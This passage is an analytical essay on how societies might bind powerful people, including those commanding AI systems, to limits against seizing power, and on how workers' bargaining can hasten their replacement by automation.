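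Forethought gives several reasons why powerful people might agree to such limits and keep them. Most leaders don't yet know who will be in a position to seize power, and few would want a rival to do it. Some would take power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove might prevent many attempts. Powerful people may also defend a limit once it protects them. For example, legislators who receive regular reports from AI companies have a reason to object if the president stops the reports.

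None of this ensures that a limit will survive. The 2% chance of repeal might rise sharply once the people who won the guarantee can no longer strike, and a ruler with obedient machines can either amend a constitution or ignore it. A guarantee is much stronger if engineers, judges or rival politicians would lose something when it ended. Displaced people have to arrange this while they still have something to offer those groups.

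Rules written early may also be wrong. A legislature in 2026 can't know which posts will matter in 2036, and a rule that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. This matters less for simple limits, such as a ban on one person commanding most of an army's weapons, than for detailed instructions about how an AI model should behave.

Bargaining can also speed up the replacement that workers fear. Mill owners looked for a self-acting mule because the spinners kept striking. Similarly, an employer who expects tough demands next year has a reason to test software this year. Workers who wait may lose their leverage before they use it, but if they demand too much when the software is nearly ready, their employer may buy it sooner.

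An early bargain would also need the engineers to join while they are still doing well. Many may not believe their own jobs are at risk until their employer has a replacement.
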